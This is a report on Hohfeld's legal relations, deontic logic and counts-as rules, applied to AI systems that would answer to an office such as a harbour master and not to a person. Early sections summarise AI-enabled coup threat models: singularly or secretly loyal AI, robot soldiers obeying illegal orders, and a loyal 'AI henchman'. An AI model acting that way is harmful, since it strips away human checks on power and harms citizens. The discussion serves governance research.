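# Formal accounts of legal power and office as a basis for AI systems that answer to roles

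## What would it mean for an AI to answer to an office and not to a person?

An office is a position created by rules, with its own powers and duties, that different people can hold in turn. Judges, treasurers and harbour masters all hold offices. When a harbour master retires, the post remains, and its powers pass automatically to the successor. The retired harbour master can no longer close the port, even if they know it better than the successor does.

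Several bodies of theory describe this arrangement exactly. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld set out a scheme of basic legal relations. One of these is the legal power, an ability that rules give someone to change another's legal position by an act. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, took its modern form in work that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. Later logicians and computer scientists studied how an act comes to count as official and what it means to act in a role.

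The theories bear on AI because AI systems now act on instructions, often with real consequences. A system's principal is the person, body or office whose instructions it should act on. A system usually recognises its principal by an account, a password or a place in the conversation, all of which pick out whoever is at the keyboard. A system that answered to an office would have to work out whether that person holds the office and whether the office's powers cover the request.

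### Loyalty within the law

Lawyers have mostly analyzed AI agents through the law of agency. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an agent as someone with authority to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. That authority is actual when the principal confers it, and ostensible when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party reasonably to rely on it. A principal trying to escape the consequences will often argue that the agent exceeded its authority, so agency law deals extensively with the limits on agents. An office also limits the authority of the person giving the orders and sets when that authority ends.

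*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal except where the act would be illegal. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to government. They want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors" that bear duties without holding rights, and to require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. They contrast these agents with the "AI henchman", a system that is loyal to a human principal and obeys the law only when breaking it would do the principal more harm than good, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

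In government, the threat of prosecution or a lawsuit restrains human officials but not an AI. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to keep medicine from a prisoner. The missed doses permanently damage the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI and the state has strong immunity from suit, the prisoner has nobody to sue. In a shorter essay, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that Congress fund government AI agents only if the government first shows that they follow the law. They appeal to the old ideal of "a government of laws, not of men".

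That ideal is very close to answering to an office, but the proposal falls slightly short of it. For simplicity, O'Keefe and colleagues assume a single human principal, though they grant in a footnote that more complicated arrangements are perhaps more likely in reality. Their working definition of breaking the law is acting against a legal duty. Suppose that a harbour master who left office this morning tells an AI system to close the port. Closing a port is not a crime, but the former harbour master no longer has the power to order it. An agent that screened instructions only for illegal acts could let the order through. A capable agent might catch the problem by reading the statute, but only if it checked who may give the order as well as whether the act breaks a duty.

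The article does discuss legal power in its pages on constitutional government. O'Keefe and colleagues write that officials act legitimately only under powers that the people granted them through law, and they cite Alexander Hamilton's view that an act contrary to the official's commission is void. A void act fails to have its intended legal effect because the official lacked the power to produce it, and it need not be an offence.

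The survey *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that proposals in this literature lean heavily on common-law agency and leave out civil, international, religious and customary law. This omission is less of a problem for accounts based on office than for those based on agency doctrine, because most legal systems have offices such as mayor and harbour master. The rules on when an officeholder's acts are void will still differ between systems.

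### Why loyalty to a leader is dangerous

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, gives an alarming reason to care whether an AI answers to an office or to a person. It argues that even dictators need soldiers to carry out orders and civil servants to run ministries, and that this dependence has long been a check on power because some of these people refuse. AI systems that could replace them would remove that check, and a leader could push for systems that are "singularly loyal" to one person. The report names two further risks, AI systems with secret loyalties and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems, but singular loyalty is the one that concerns the difference between an office and the person who holds it.

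This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that they obey his orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first, so the robots will obey some illegal orders.

Davidson and colleagues argue that it is hard to train a system to put the law first because correct behaviour is hard to specify. Institutional leaders have legitimate authority, and a military AI that ignored the commander-in-chief would be useless and probably unlawful. Authorities may also disagree about what is legal, and a system with little context is easy to mislead about recent events. The idea of an office helps with the first difficulty, leaders' legitimate authority. A president's orders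 bind because of the office and only within its powers, so a system that could represent those limits would have grounds to obey a routine order and refuse one that exceeds them. The idea helps much less when someone gives the system false information, because people can also lie about who holds an office.

Loyalty to offices might also not stop an executive coup, in which an elected leader fills the courts and legislature with loyalists and changes the law step by step. If the steps are all lawful, a system that answers faithfully to the offices involved will comply with each one. Tom Davidson described this kind of coup in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Asked for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, he said about 10%, but called the number "very made up".

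### Can an AI be too loyal to the law?

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, had doubts about the remedy. Law is often unclear, and he was only 90% sure that the United States Air Force is constitutional, since the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but not an air force. He also thought law can make a country too stable. The United States exists because part of the British realm broke away illegally, and Filan thought it was probably good that such breaks sometimes succeed, especially under an authoritarian government. Machines that enforced the existing order without exception would prevent them.

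Davidson first replied that nobody should freeze today's rules, and that a sensible system would leave room for changing the law by an agreed process. He then conceded that even a nuanced version might lock in too much. I think many readers will find his point about defaults stronger. Today a power struggle settles a constitutional crisis. When a state automates its army and administration, the builders of those systems cannot avoid deciding in advance what the machines will do if, say, California declares independence.

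Davidson suggested that when the law is unclear, an AI could act as it predicts the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition is meant to stop AIs from following a court that joined a coup. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a similar rule and note that many legal questions that bind the executive never reach a court, and that an AI must not factor its own chances of bribing a judge or hiding evidence into its prediction. They also ask what happens when the president, who has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, reads it differently from the AI, and whether a single district judge could redirect every law-following AI at once. They suggest using randomly chosen panels of judges to address the latter problem.

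All of these worries apply to a system that answers to offices, because law creates offices. But they are most serious where the law is contested or unjust, and most of what officeholders do is far from a constitutional crisis. It makes sense to find out first whether the ordinary cases have clear answers.

### A port, a mayor and two harbour masters

In a hypothetical town, a Port Act creates the office of harbour master. The mayor appoints and removes the harbour master by signed decree, and the harbour master closes the port by signed notice. Ana holds the office until noon on 1 June, and Ben holds it from then on. An AI system works the port's signals, keeps its records and takes instructions from the harbour master.

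Before noon, "Ana" and "the harbour master" pick out the same woman. A system that confused the two would behave perfectly well all morning.

Deontic logic is the natural first tool for writing down the rules of such a port. Let p stand for any statement, for instance "ships stay outside the harbour", and write Op for "it is obligatory that p". With ¬ for "not", the other notions follow:

- Permission: Pp = ¬O¬p. Something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory.
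- Prohibition: Fp = O¬p. Something is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory.

Fourteenth-century philosophers already used these equivalences, according to Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara's opening chapter in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2013). Leibniz later described the permitted as what is possible for a good person to do, and the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do.

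Modern logicians interpret the symbols using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. A world is acceptable relative to the actual world if everything obligatory in the actual world holds in it. Op is true when p holds in all the acceptable worlds, Pp when p holds in at least one, and Fp when p holds in none. *From Ideal Worlds to Ideality* uses the common shorthand for obligation, truth in all "deontically ideal" worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* caution that such language "is not innocent". A world may meet every obligation and still be far from ideal in other ways.

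The benchmark system, standard deontic logic, adds two main principles to ordinary logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out. With → for "if … then", they are:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is too, so is its second part.
- Op → ¬O¬p. Obligations do not conflict.

The second holds because the logic assumes at least one acceptable world. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, p would have to be both true and false in that world. A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory, mostly as a technical convenience. The system rightly doesn't allow p to be inferred from Op, since people break their obligations.

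It doesn't handle what they ought to do next well, though. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a puzzle that can be adapted to the port. Suppose the mayor has told Ana to keep the port open, and four sentences are true: (1) she ought to keep it open; (2) it ought to be that, if she keeps it open, she sends ships no closure warning; (3) if she does not keep it open, she ought to send the warning; and (4) she does not keep it open. By the first principle, (1) and (2) imply that she ought not to send the warning, but (3) and (4) imply that she ought to. The second principle rules out having both, yet all four sentences could be true together. Logicians responded by adding special operators for conditional obligation, though they still disagree about which inferences those operators should allow.

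### What the logic of duty leaves out

Standard deontic logic also cannot express how an officeholder changes what is permitted. Suppose ships may enter the harbour on Monday, but Ana, acting in her office, signs a notice that forbids them to enter on Tuesday. The logic can describe each day with its own set of acceptable worlds. It has no formula for the act that replaced the first set with the second, or for the fact that Ana's signature has this effect while a deckhand's would not.

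Sichelman (2025) states the limit in general terms in *The Order of Physical Law*, which borrows from legal theory to rethink physics. Standard deontic logic covers only first-order relations, meaning duties and their absence, so any change in the rules has to come from outside the system. In his example, a stranger who walks onto someone's land breaks a duty but doesn't change it, while the landowner can remove the duty by giving the stranger permission to enter.

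The duty can be written as a conditional: if Ana signs, ships ought to stay out. Sichelman allows that first-order relations, together with a logic whose rules admit exceptions, can fully specify duties that take effect only when some event triggers them. But such a formula treats Ana's signature like a storm warning, as an event that sets off a duty. It does not record that the signature worked because she held an office, or that the same signature stops working at noon. To record that, a logic needs some way to express legal power, and also immunity, which a person has when someone else has no power to change their legal position.

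Seven tests on the port show what a fuller account would have to deliver.

1. In May, Ana signs a notice that closes the port and gives no end date. Ben takes over on 1 June and signs nothing. Does Ana's notice stand under Ben?

2. At 1 pm on 1 June Ana signs another closing notice. Nobody has cancelled her login, so the signature checks out and the notice reaches the AI system by the usual channel. What is the notice worth? Formal work has trouble here too. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025), which models power in a logic of what agents bring about, takes up the objection that its symbol for possibility means physical possibility, whereas Hohfeld kept legal power apart from the physical power to act.

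3. While she is still in office, Ana asks the system for a rival's records, for her own private use. Her login is valid and harbour masters do consult records. Is this an instruction from the harbour master?

4. The mayor orders Ana to keep the port open, and she signs a closing notice anyway. Is the port closed? Has she done wrong? A logic of duty has room only for the second question.

5. Ana, in office and on official paper, dismisses an auditor whom the Act protects from dismissal by the harbour master. Does the auditor still have a job, and should the AI system cut off the auditor's access?

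6. The mayor then signs a decree that gives Ana the power to dismiss the auditor. Mayoral decrees do make and unmake harbour masters. Can one also enlarge the office, when it was the Act that created it? Sichelman would call this a third-order matter, since it concerns a change in someone's power to change duties.

7. Two people each hold a signed decree of appointment. One tells the system to close the port and the other tells it to keep the port open. Waiting for the dispute to end may look like the safe course, but Davidson's account of coups gives a reason for doubt: if a tenth of a country's military systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing in the confusion, he thought, the tenth would be enough.

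## How does a legal power differ from a permission?

A deckhand who wrote a notice closing the port would break no rule, but the port would stay open. The deckhand is permitted to write the notice but lacks Ana's power to close the port. People might well say that both have "a right" to sign, which makes the difference easy to miss.

Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that judges used "right" for four different things and switched between them mid-argument. The word is still ambiguous. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, describe the right of Hungarian citizens to know what their politicians own. Members of parliament must submit declarations of assets for publication whether or not anyone asks, while local representatives must do so only when a citizen inquires. Citizens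 therefore have a claim on members of parliament but a power over local representatives, because a citizen's inquiry creates the representative's duty.

### Hohfeld's eight positions

Hohfeld thought the fundamental legal relations were too basic to define formally, so he arranged them in pairs. Two positions are correlatives if they are the same relation described from each party's side. For instance, the mayor's right that Ana keep the port open is the same relation as Ana's duty to the mayor to keep it open. Two positions are opposites if having one means lacking the other.

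| Position | Correlative (what the other party has) | Opposite (what the holder lacks) | At the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, or claim | Duty | No-right | The mayor has ordered Ana to keep the port open, so the mayor has a right that she do it and she has a duty to. |
| Privilege | No-right | Duty | While the port is open a captain may sail in, and Ana has no right that the captain stay out. |
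| Power | Liability | Disability | Ana can close the port by signed notice, and captains are liable to acquire a duty to stay out. |
| Immunity | Disability | Liability | Ana cannot dismiss the auditor, who has an immunity against her. |

The first two rows are deontic logic with the parties named. A privilege is a permission that holds towards a particular person. Hohfeld's example is a man who owns a salad and promises Y never to eat it. He loses the privilege of eating it as regards Y but keeps it as regards everyone else.

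The privilege of walking onto your land is the opposite of a duty to stay off it, not of a duty to walk there, so someone who has contracted to walk there has both the privilege and the duty to go. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* notes the resulting asymmetry. A no-right is the negation of a right, but a privilege is the absence of a duty to do the contrary, which is how the logic in the previous section defined permission.

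The last two rows concern changes to legal positions. Hohfeld likened the contrast between a power and an immunity to the contrast between a right and a privilege. A right is a claim on someone else, and a privilege is freedom from such a claim. Likewise, a power is control over someone's legal position, and an immunity is freedom from that control.

### Powers, officers and "authority"

On Hohfeld's account, legal relations can change through facts that nobody controls or through facts that somebody controls. In the second case, the person whose control is paramount has the legal power to make the change. Suppose A mails B an offer to sell B land worth $15,000 for $10,000. B can now bind them both to the sale by mailing an acceptance, and Hohfeld valued that power at about $5,000.

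In this vocabulary, a liability is exposure to someone else's power, and a person can have one without yet having a duty. A Virginia statute made certain men "liable to serve as jurors", and Hohfeld read it as creating no duty until the litigants and court officers took the steps that called a particular man to serve. A liability can also benefit the person who has it. If Ana signs a notice reopening the port, captains gain a privilege because they are exposed to her power.

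Taken literally, Hohfeld's definition covers too much. One of his own examples of a changed legal relation is an assault, which gives the victim the privilege of self-defence. The attacker controls whether the assault happens, yet few lawyers would call it the exercise of a legal power. *Legal Power*, a 2017 paper by Lindahl and David Reidhav, narrows the idea to acts that have their legal effect only if they manifest an intention to achieve it. If Ana spills oil in the harbour, she may have to pay for the clean-up whatever she intended, but her notice closing the port takes effect only because it expresses an intention to close it.

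Hohfeld wrote little about public office, but he compared the powers of public officers to those of agents. His example is a sheriff who holds a writ of execution, a court order to sell a debtor's property. The writ lets the sheriff transfer the debtor's land, which he could otherwise no more do than a stranger could. It changes the landowner's immunity into a liability, though perhaps only for some parcels, since the law may exempt others. So an officer can have a power over someone in one matter but not in another. The comparison with agents is limited, because a principal chooses to give an agent powers, whereas the debtor did not choose the sheriff and the captains did not choose Ana.

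Hohfeld called the word "authority" "very ambiguous and slippery". People use it both for the facts that authorise someone and for the powers that those facts create. At the port, the mayor's signing of the decree is a fact, and Ana's ability to close the port is a power that results from it. An AI system that stored both under one heading, "Ana: authorised", would have trouble at noon on 1 June, when Ana's power ends but it is still true that the mayor signed the decree.

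He also separated operative facts, which change legal relations, from evidential facts, which only help to prove them. A written contract changes the parties' legal relations when one party delivers it to the other. If someone produces it in court a year later, it is evidence of that earlier event. The copy of Ana's decree in the AI system's files is also evidence, and her login is weaker evidence.

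### Test 4: a closure that is valid and forbidden

In the passage most useful for applying his account to AI systems, Hohfeld warns against confusing a landowner's legal power to sell with the physical power to do what selling requires, or with the privilege of selling. Suppose X owns land and has promised Y not to sell it to Z. X still has the legal power to sell to Z, and has the privilege of doing so as regards everyone except Y, to whom X owes a duty not to. If X sells anyway, Z gets the land, but X has breached the duty to Y.

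Test 4 has the same structure. Ana's notice closes the port despite the mayor's order to keep it open, because the Act gives the harbour master the power to close it and she used that power in the right form. Assuming the mayor may give her such orders, she also did wrong, because she owed the mayor a duty not to close the port. The mayor can discipline or remove her. A captain who sails in while the port is closed also breaches a duty, and can't use the mayor's order as an excuse.

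Whether the notice takes effect depends on how the rule is drafted. If the Act let the harbour master close the port only with the mayor's consent, a notice issued without it would have no legal effect. The Act as described does not require consent, and an order to Ana does not add that requirement.

The AI system should therefore switch the signals to "closed". If it refused because Ana was in breach, the signals would indicate to captains that they could enter a port that was legally shut. But if she asked the system to draft the notice before she signed it, drafting it would help her break a duty, and a law-following agent of the kind O'Keefe and his co-authors propose might have reason to decline.

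### Test 5: a dismissal that does nothing

Ana's letter dismissing the auditor is void, so the auditor still has the job. Because the Act protects the auditor from dismissal by the harbour master, the auditor has an immunity and Ana has a disability. The AI system should keep the auditor's access in place, since the only reason to remove it would be a dismissal, and the auditor has not been dismissed.

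Ana may not have done anything wrong. In the handbook edited by Gabbay and colleagues, Davide Grossi and Andrew Jones quote the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin on constitutive rules, which create the thing they describe. He wrote that the result of failing to comply with such a rule is "not breach or violation of any obligation, nor an offence, but nullity". A chess player who announces checkmate when the king can still escape simply has not checkmated anyone. Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, takes a similar contrast from the logician David Makinson. Someone who acts without permission has to expect a sanction, but someone who acts without power has not done the thing at all.

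*Commanding and Defining* (2017) reports that Bulygin and Carlos Alchourrón treated power-conferring rules as definitions, which make no behaviour obligatory, forbidden or permitted. It also discusses the objections that this account is vague about what the rules define and cannot explain why they are normative. Neither objection affects the auditor's job, which requires only that an act can be invalid without being an offence.

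However, acts can fail for more than one reason. Contreras (2024), in *Validity and Invalidation*, describes the usual legal view that the law sets conditions for exercising a power and an attempt that doesn't meet them is invalid. If Ana forgot to sign a closing notice, the notice would be invalid even though she has the power to close the port. Bulygin counted conditions about the person, the procedure and the subject matter as part of competence. Duarte (2024), in *Immunities as Mere Propositions About the Law*, thinks this conflates separate rules. He argues that a lawmaker who skips a required hearing is still the competent lawmaker, whether or not the resulting law is valid.

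Duarte's narrower notion seems more useful to an AI system because the two failures call for different responses. The system can send an unsigned notice back to Ana for a signature, but it should not send back the dismissal letter, because redrafting would not make the letter work.

### Could a power be a kind of permission?

It would be simpler to do without powers and say that Ana has the power to close the port if she is permitted to close it. The formal tradition that Marek Sergot surveys in the same handbook makes this tempting. Its founders, the Swedish philosophers Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl, combined deontic logic with an operator for action. Write E(a, F) for "a sees to it that F" and P, as before, for permission. Sergot's example is a fence between two neighbours. Part of what it means for a to have a right to put up the fence is:

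P E(a, fence) ∧ ¬P E(b, no fence)

In words, a is permitted to see to it that there is a fence, and b is not permitted to see to it that there is none. Kanger called permissions like a's "power", though Markovich points out that Hohfeld's notion of power is different.

Kanger combined duties, permissions and actions in every consistent way and so distinguished 26 possible relations between two people over a single state of affairs. Lindahl reached 35, or 127 in a finer version, and Sergot's chapter reaches 255.

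None of them is a Hohfeldian power, as the port example shows. In test 4, Ana has a duty not to close the port, so P E(Ana, port closed) is false. If a power were a permission, she would have no power to close the port, and it would be open.

The Act in test 5 can be read in two ways. If protecting the auditor means forbidding the dismissal, then P E(Ana, auditor dismissed) is also false, and the two cases look alike even though the port is closed and the auditor still has the job. The result is worse if the Act instead withholds the power without forbidding anything. In this logic whatever is not forbidden is permitted, so Ana is permitted to dismiss the auditor and, on the theory being tested, has the very power that the Act withholds.

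Sergot writes that legal power cannot be reduced to permission and also differs from practical possibility. His example, from Makinson, is someone with the power to effect a marriage who may lack both the permission and the practical means to use it. Lindahl's 2017 definition also distinguishes power from permissibility and practical ability.

Duarte holds a subtler version of the permission view. He calls a power-conferring norm a "constitutive permission", which makes possible a kind of act that nobody could otherwise perform and also permits that kind of act. Other norms can still forbid particular instances, much as a country can have both freedom of speech and a law against slander. This version passes test 4. The law permits harbour masters to close the port, and they keep that power even though the mayor has forbidden one closure.

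But suppose the mayor forbids Ana ever to close the port, for any reason. A notice she signs would still close it, so it is hard to see what the general permission contributes. Duarte argues first that the law does not generally forbid the act, but in this case Ana has a duty never to perform it. He also argues that a legislature authorises the use of a power by creating it. That is a reasonable guess about most legislatures, but the notice would take effect even if it were wrong.

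The same difficulty arises in legal systems where a thief who sells stolen goods to an innocent buyer can pass on good title, even though the law permits no such sale. Duarte thinks his distinction between kinds and instances resolves this example, but it does so only if a kind of act can be permitted when none of its instances are.

People who build software for legal rules have generally kept power and permission separate. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), which describes the language eFLINT, distinguishes between what an actor can physically do, what is permitted, and what has institutional effect. It directly states the lesson of test 4, that someone who lacks permission to do something may still have the power to do it.

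### Markovich's formulas

If powers are not permissions, a logic needs another way to express them. Markovich gives formulas for all eight of Hohfeld's positions, and this report replaces most of her symbols with words. Duty(x→y, A) means that x owes y a duty that A, and the other positions follow the same pattern.

- Claim(y, E(x, F)) ↔ Duty(x→y, E(x, F)). A claim is a duty seen from the other end.
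- No-claim(y, E(x, F)) ↔ ¬Claim(y, E(x, F)). This is Hohfeld's no-right.
- Privilege(x→y, E(x, F)) ↔ ¬Duty(x→y, ¬E(x, F)). A privilege is the absence of a duty to refrain.
- Power(x→y, E(x, F)) ↔ Liability(y, E(x, F)).
- Disability(x→y, E(x, F)) ↔ ¬Power(x→y, E(x, F)).
- Immunity(y, E(x, F)) ↔ ¬Liability(y, E(x, F)).

These show how the positions fit together, but not what any of them does. For that Markovich describes what follows from having each one.

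She begins with duty, where the puzzle is what makes y the person to whom x owes it. Makinson had suggested that y is whoever can start legal action if x fails. Sergot objected that people can start legal action without any grounds and lose. Markovich's answer is that y would have a claim against the courts. With j for the judiciary and □ for legal necessity:

Duty(x→y, E(x, F)) ↔ □(¬E(x, F) → Claim(y, E(j, x compensates for F)))

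So x owes y a duty if, necessarily, whenever x fails to perform it, y has a claim that the courts make x compensate.

Power also gets a conditional. Here F has to be a legal utterance in a broad sense, such as a notice, a sale or a will:

Power(x→y, E(x, F)) ↔ □(E(x, F) → y's new position)

The "new position" is the presence or absence of a duty or a power. The conditional form is needed because people have powers even when they are not using them. If Markovich signed a paper transferring Trump Tower to her reader, even with witnesses and all the right phrases, it would have no legal effect because she lacks the power to transfer the building.

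Test 4 gives the right result. Ana has a power over the captains, she owes the mayor a duty not to use it, and she uses it. These three statements are consistent, and together they imply that the captains' position changes and that the mayor has a complaint.

Test 5 comes out only in part. Negating the power formula gives:

Disability(x→y, E(x, F)) ↔ ◊(E(x, F) ∧ ¬(y's new position))

The symbol ◊ means "it can happen that", so the formula means that Ana could sign a dismissal and leave the auditor's position unchanged. It doesn't follow that her actual letter leaves it unchanged, which is what the auditor wants to know. Markovich accepts a similar complaint about her treatment of privilege as a consequence of using legal necessity. To answer the auditor's question correctly, one would have to add a rule that positions of this kind change only when someone with the power changes them.

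A deeper problem is that the model can't represent a change in duties. The necessity operator obeys a logic called S5, in which anything necessary in one possible situation is necessary in all of them. The formula for duty equates a duty with a necessity, so the captains' duty to stay out exists either in every situation the model contains or in none, and Ana's signature can't create it.

Markovich grants that her formula allows "trivial" powers and does not fully express how a power triggers a change. As a partial remedy, she borrows an update from public announcement logic, which models how information changes when someone announces something. The update discards the situations in which Ana does not sign, so the captains' position is checked only in those that remain. Later logics use such updates as their main device.

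### Is an immunity anything at all?

In Markovich's formulas, an immunity is merely the absence of a liability. Duarte concludes from the same observation that immunity is not a legal position at all. He starts from the premise that people hold legal positions only because some norm confers them. Norms do confer powers, but he argues that no norm could confer an immunity.

He imagines a lawmaker called Philetas. If Philetas has power over sheep and a higher authority enacts "Philetas is not competent on sheep", the law changes because he loses that power. If he never had it, the same sentence only describes the law, as an encyclopedia might. So when people speak of an immunity, they mean either a claim that someone who holds a power not use it in a certain way, or simply that the power does not exist.

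Duarte considers two replies. The first is that a norm giving a power to Philetas also denies it to everyone else. Duarte answers that it does not, since another norm could give someone else the same power. The second is that courts recognise immunities. If Chloe refuses to pay a debt that an official had no power to impose, a judge may well say that she has an immunity. On Duarte's view, the judge is only reporting that the debt doesn't exist.

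Duarte is surely right that immunities add nothing to a complete list of powers, because anyone with the list can infer the immunities from the powers it omits. But his account handles the auditor awkwardly. Suppose the Act gives Ana, the harbour master, a general power to dismiss port staff and adds that she shall not dismiss the auditor. If the auditor has only a claim that Ana not use her power, test 5 has the structure of test 4, and the dismissal might be wrongful but valid. Duarte can say that the prohibition is also a condition of validity or that it narrows the power, since he accepts that both kinds of norm exist. In either case, a norm protects the auditor from any effective dismissal by Ana, and Hohfeld called that protection an immunity.

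A further difficulty is that a clause may start to matter only after the law changes. Suppose that Ana has no power over staff when the Act is passed, so the clause protecting the auditor seems to have no effect. Ten years later, a new rule lets harbour masters dismiss "any employee of the port". Whether this includes the auditor may depend on the old clause, which could hardly be so if the clause merely described the law at the time the Act was passed. Duarte similarly says that clauses making a power exclusive are redundant until someone else gets an overlapping power, and then they limit it.

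American tax law has treated immunities as things that a legislature can grant and a company can lose. Hohfeld cites a case in which the Supreme Court compared two company charters. One granted "rights, privileges, and immunities" and the other left out the last word. The court thought the omission mattered because "immunity" expressed an exemption from tax more clearly than the other words did. Hohfeld also mentions constitutional disputes over later statutes that impaired such exemptions. Duarte could redescribe these immunities as limits on the power to tax, but the redescription would still have to record which company benefits and whether the benefit can be sold, so it would look much like a list of immunities.

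In practice, an AI system should store protective clauses explicitly. A port's records will rarely contain a complete list of everyone's powers, so a system that found no rule about dismissing auditors could not tell whether the power did not exist or the file granting it was missing.

### Whose power is it after noon?

All of these relations hold between persons. Hohfeld wrote about X and Y, Markovich's formulas range over a finite set of agents, and Duarte's model norm gives its power to Philetas by name. In the port example, these accounts give Ana one power before noon and Ben another afterwards. Their notation doesn't represent this as a single power passing from Ana to Ben. Duarte leaves it to separate norms to determine when a power-holder is competent, but an AI system would need those norms at noon.

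A legal position doesn't always pass to the next holder of an office or property. In another of Hohfeld's tax cases, a buyer acquired a railroad's franchise and property at a foreclosure sale. The court held that the railroad's tax immunity did not pass to the buyer, because the legislature had meant it for the original company alone. By contrast, all of the harbour master's powers pass from Ana to Ben.

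Markovich's formula for duty suggests a way to represent this. Its letter j stands for the judiciary as a whole, and she raises the possibility of reading it as the role of a judge, not a particular person. The j stays in the formula when judges retire. One could add a letter h for the harbour master and give the power to h, so that nothing about the power has to change on 1 June. But a role cannot sign anything itself, so the logic would also need a rule by which Ana's signature counts as an act of h before noon, and Ben's does from noon on.

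## What is the logic of "X counts as Y in context C"?

The rule that turns Ana's signature into an act of the harbour master has the form "X counts as Y in context C", which the philosopher John Searle made famous in 1969. Here X is a woman writing her name on a page, Y is the closing of a harbour, and C is the town under its Port Act. A visitor who watched her write but had never heard of the Act would not know that the harbour had been closed.

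Searle called the writing a brute fact, because it would exist without any institution, and the closure an institutional fact, because it exists only under rules. Davide Grossi and Andrew Jones (2013) illustrate the difference with chess in *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals*. A list of pieces and squares describes a position, but the rules of chess make that position checkmate. Holding an office is also an institutional fact. Smit and Buekens (2023) observe that a president is president because the country's governing institution recognises them as president, not because of any physical property.

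Searle also distinguished regulative rules, which govern things people could do anyway, from constitutive rules, which create new things to do. His test is whether the old description of the behaviour would still fit without the rule. If the town abolished a five-knot speed limit in the harbour, ships could still travel at five knots. If it abolished the Port Act, however, Ana could still sign papers but could not close the port. John Rawls had made much the same point in 1955, noting that people can throw a ball or swing a bat outside a game of baseball but cannot steal a base.

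### Eleven rules instead of twenty-four

In 1957 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross asked what purpose the Y in such rules serves. He answered with a story about the Noît-cif, an invented island tribe whose name is "fiction" spelled backwards. The tribe believes that anyone who eats the chief's food becomes tû-tû, and that anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a ceremony of purification. It is very hard to explain what tû-tû is, but the two beliefs together imply that anyone who eats the chief's food must undergo the ceremony, and that conclusion doesn't contain the word.

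Ross thought that much of the law works like this. For example, a loan creates a claim, and the debtor must pay a claim on the day it falls due. So the debtor must repay a loan on the day it falls due, and "claim" only links the loan to the duty to repay it.

Grossi and Jones make the point by counting rules, which an enlarged version of the Port Act can illustrate. Suppose there are three ways of becoming harbour master: by the mayor's decree, by promotion from deputy when the post falls vacant, and by a vote of the town council when there is no mayor. Suppose also that the post carries eight powers and duties. Linking each way of becoming harbour master directly to each power and duty takes 3 × 8 = 24 rules, such as "if the council votes for someone while there is no mayor, that person can close the port by signed notice". With "harbour master" as a middle term, the Act needs only 11 rules: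 three for who is harbour master and eight for what a harbour master can and must do. In general, linking n grounds to m consequences takes n × m rules directly, or n + m through a middle term. A fourth way of becoming harbour master would add eight rules to the direct version, but only one to the version with the middle term.

The office saves no rules in the port as first described, where the mayor's decree is the only way to become harbour master. There the direct version needs eight rules and the version with the office needs nine. So saving rules can't be the only reason to have offices. A middle term also lets people make corrections in one place. If a court finds that Ana's appointment was void, deleting the single entry "Ana is harbour master" from an AI system removes all eight powers and duties. If the system had stored the eight separately, it could easily miss one.

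Ross went further and held that words like "claim" refer to nothing. On his view, an office would be a convenient abbreviation, and an AI that answered to one would be following a list of conditions and consequences. Grossi and Jones use his account of what such terms do without endorsing his view that they are empty. Bartosz Brożek, in *On tû-tû*, rejects both parts of Ross's position, arguing that Ross fails to show that the terms lack reference and that the terms also help lawyers organise and generate legal knowledge. Corrado Roversi, in *Synthese*, defends constitutive rules against attempts to replace them with regulative rules plus some terminology. He argues that the replacement can't explain what people inside an institution are reacting to when someone violates its purpose. Townspeople who complained that Ana was closing the port to help a friend's ferry business would be appealing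 to what harbour masters are for, which is hard to find in a list of 24 rules.

For building a system, the structure of a constitutive rule matters more than the dispute about reference. The philosopher Frank Hindriks calls the conditions for applying an institutional term its connotation and the consequences of applying it its import. In *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, Sileno, Boer and van Engers are convinced by his argument that a constitutive rule without import would have no concrete role in the institution. For "the port is closed", the connotation is a signed notice from the harbour master, and the import is that ships must stay out and the signals must show "closed".

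### Jones and Sergot's conditional

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published the first logic for such rules in 1996. They write X ⇒c Y for "X counts as Y in institution c" and treat the arrow as a new primitive, whose meaning comes from the principles it obeys. Grossi and Jones list these:

- If two statements are logically equivalent, either can replace the other on either side of the arrow.
- ((X ⇒c Y) ∧ (X ⇒c Z)) → (X ⇒c (Y ∧ Z)). If X counts as Y and also as Z, it counts as both together.
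- ((X ⇒c Z) ∧ (Y ⇒c Z)) → ((X ∨ Y) ⇒c Z). If X and Y each count as Z, so does "X or Y".
- ((X ⇒c Y) ∧ (Y ⇒c Z)) → (X ⇒c Z). Counts-as rules can be chained.

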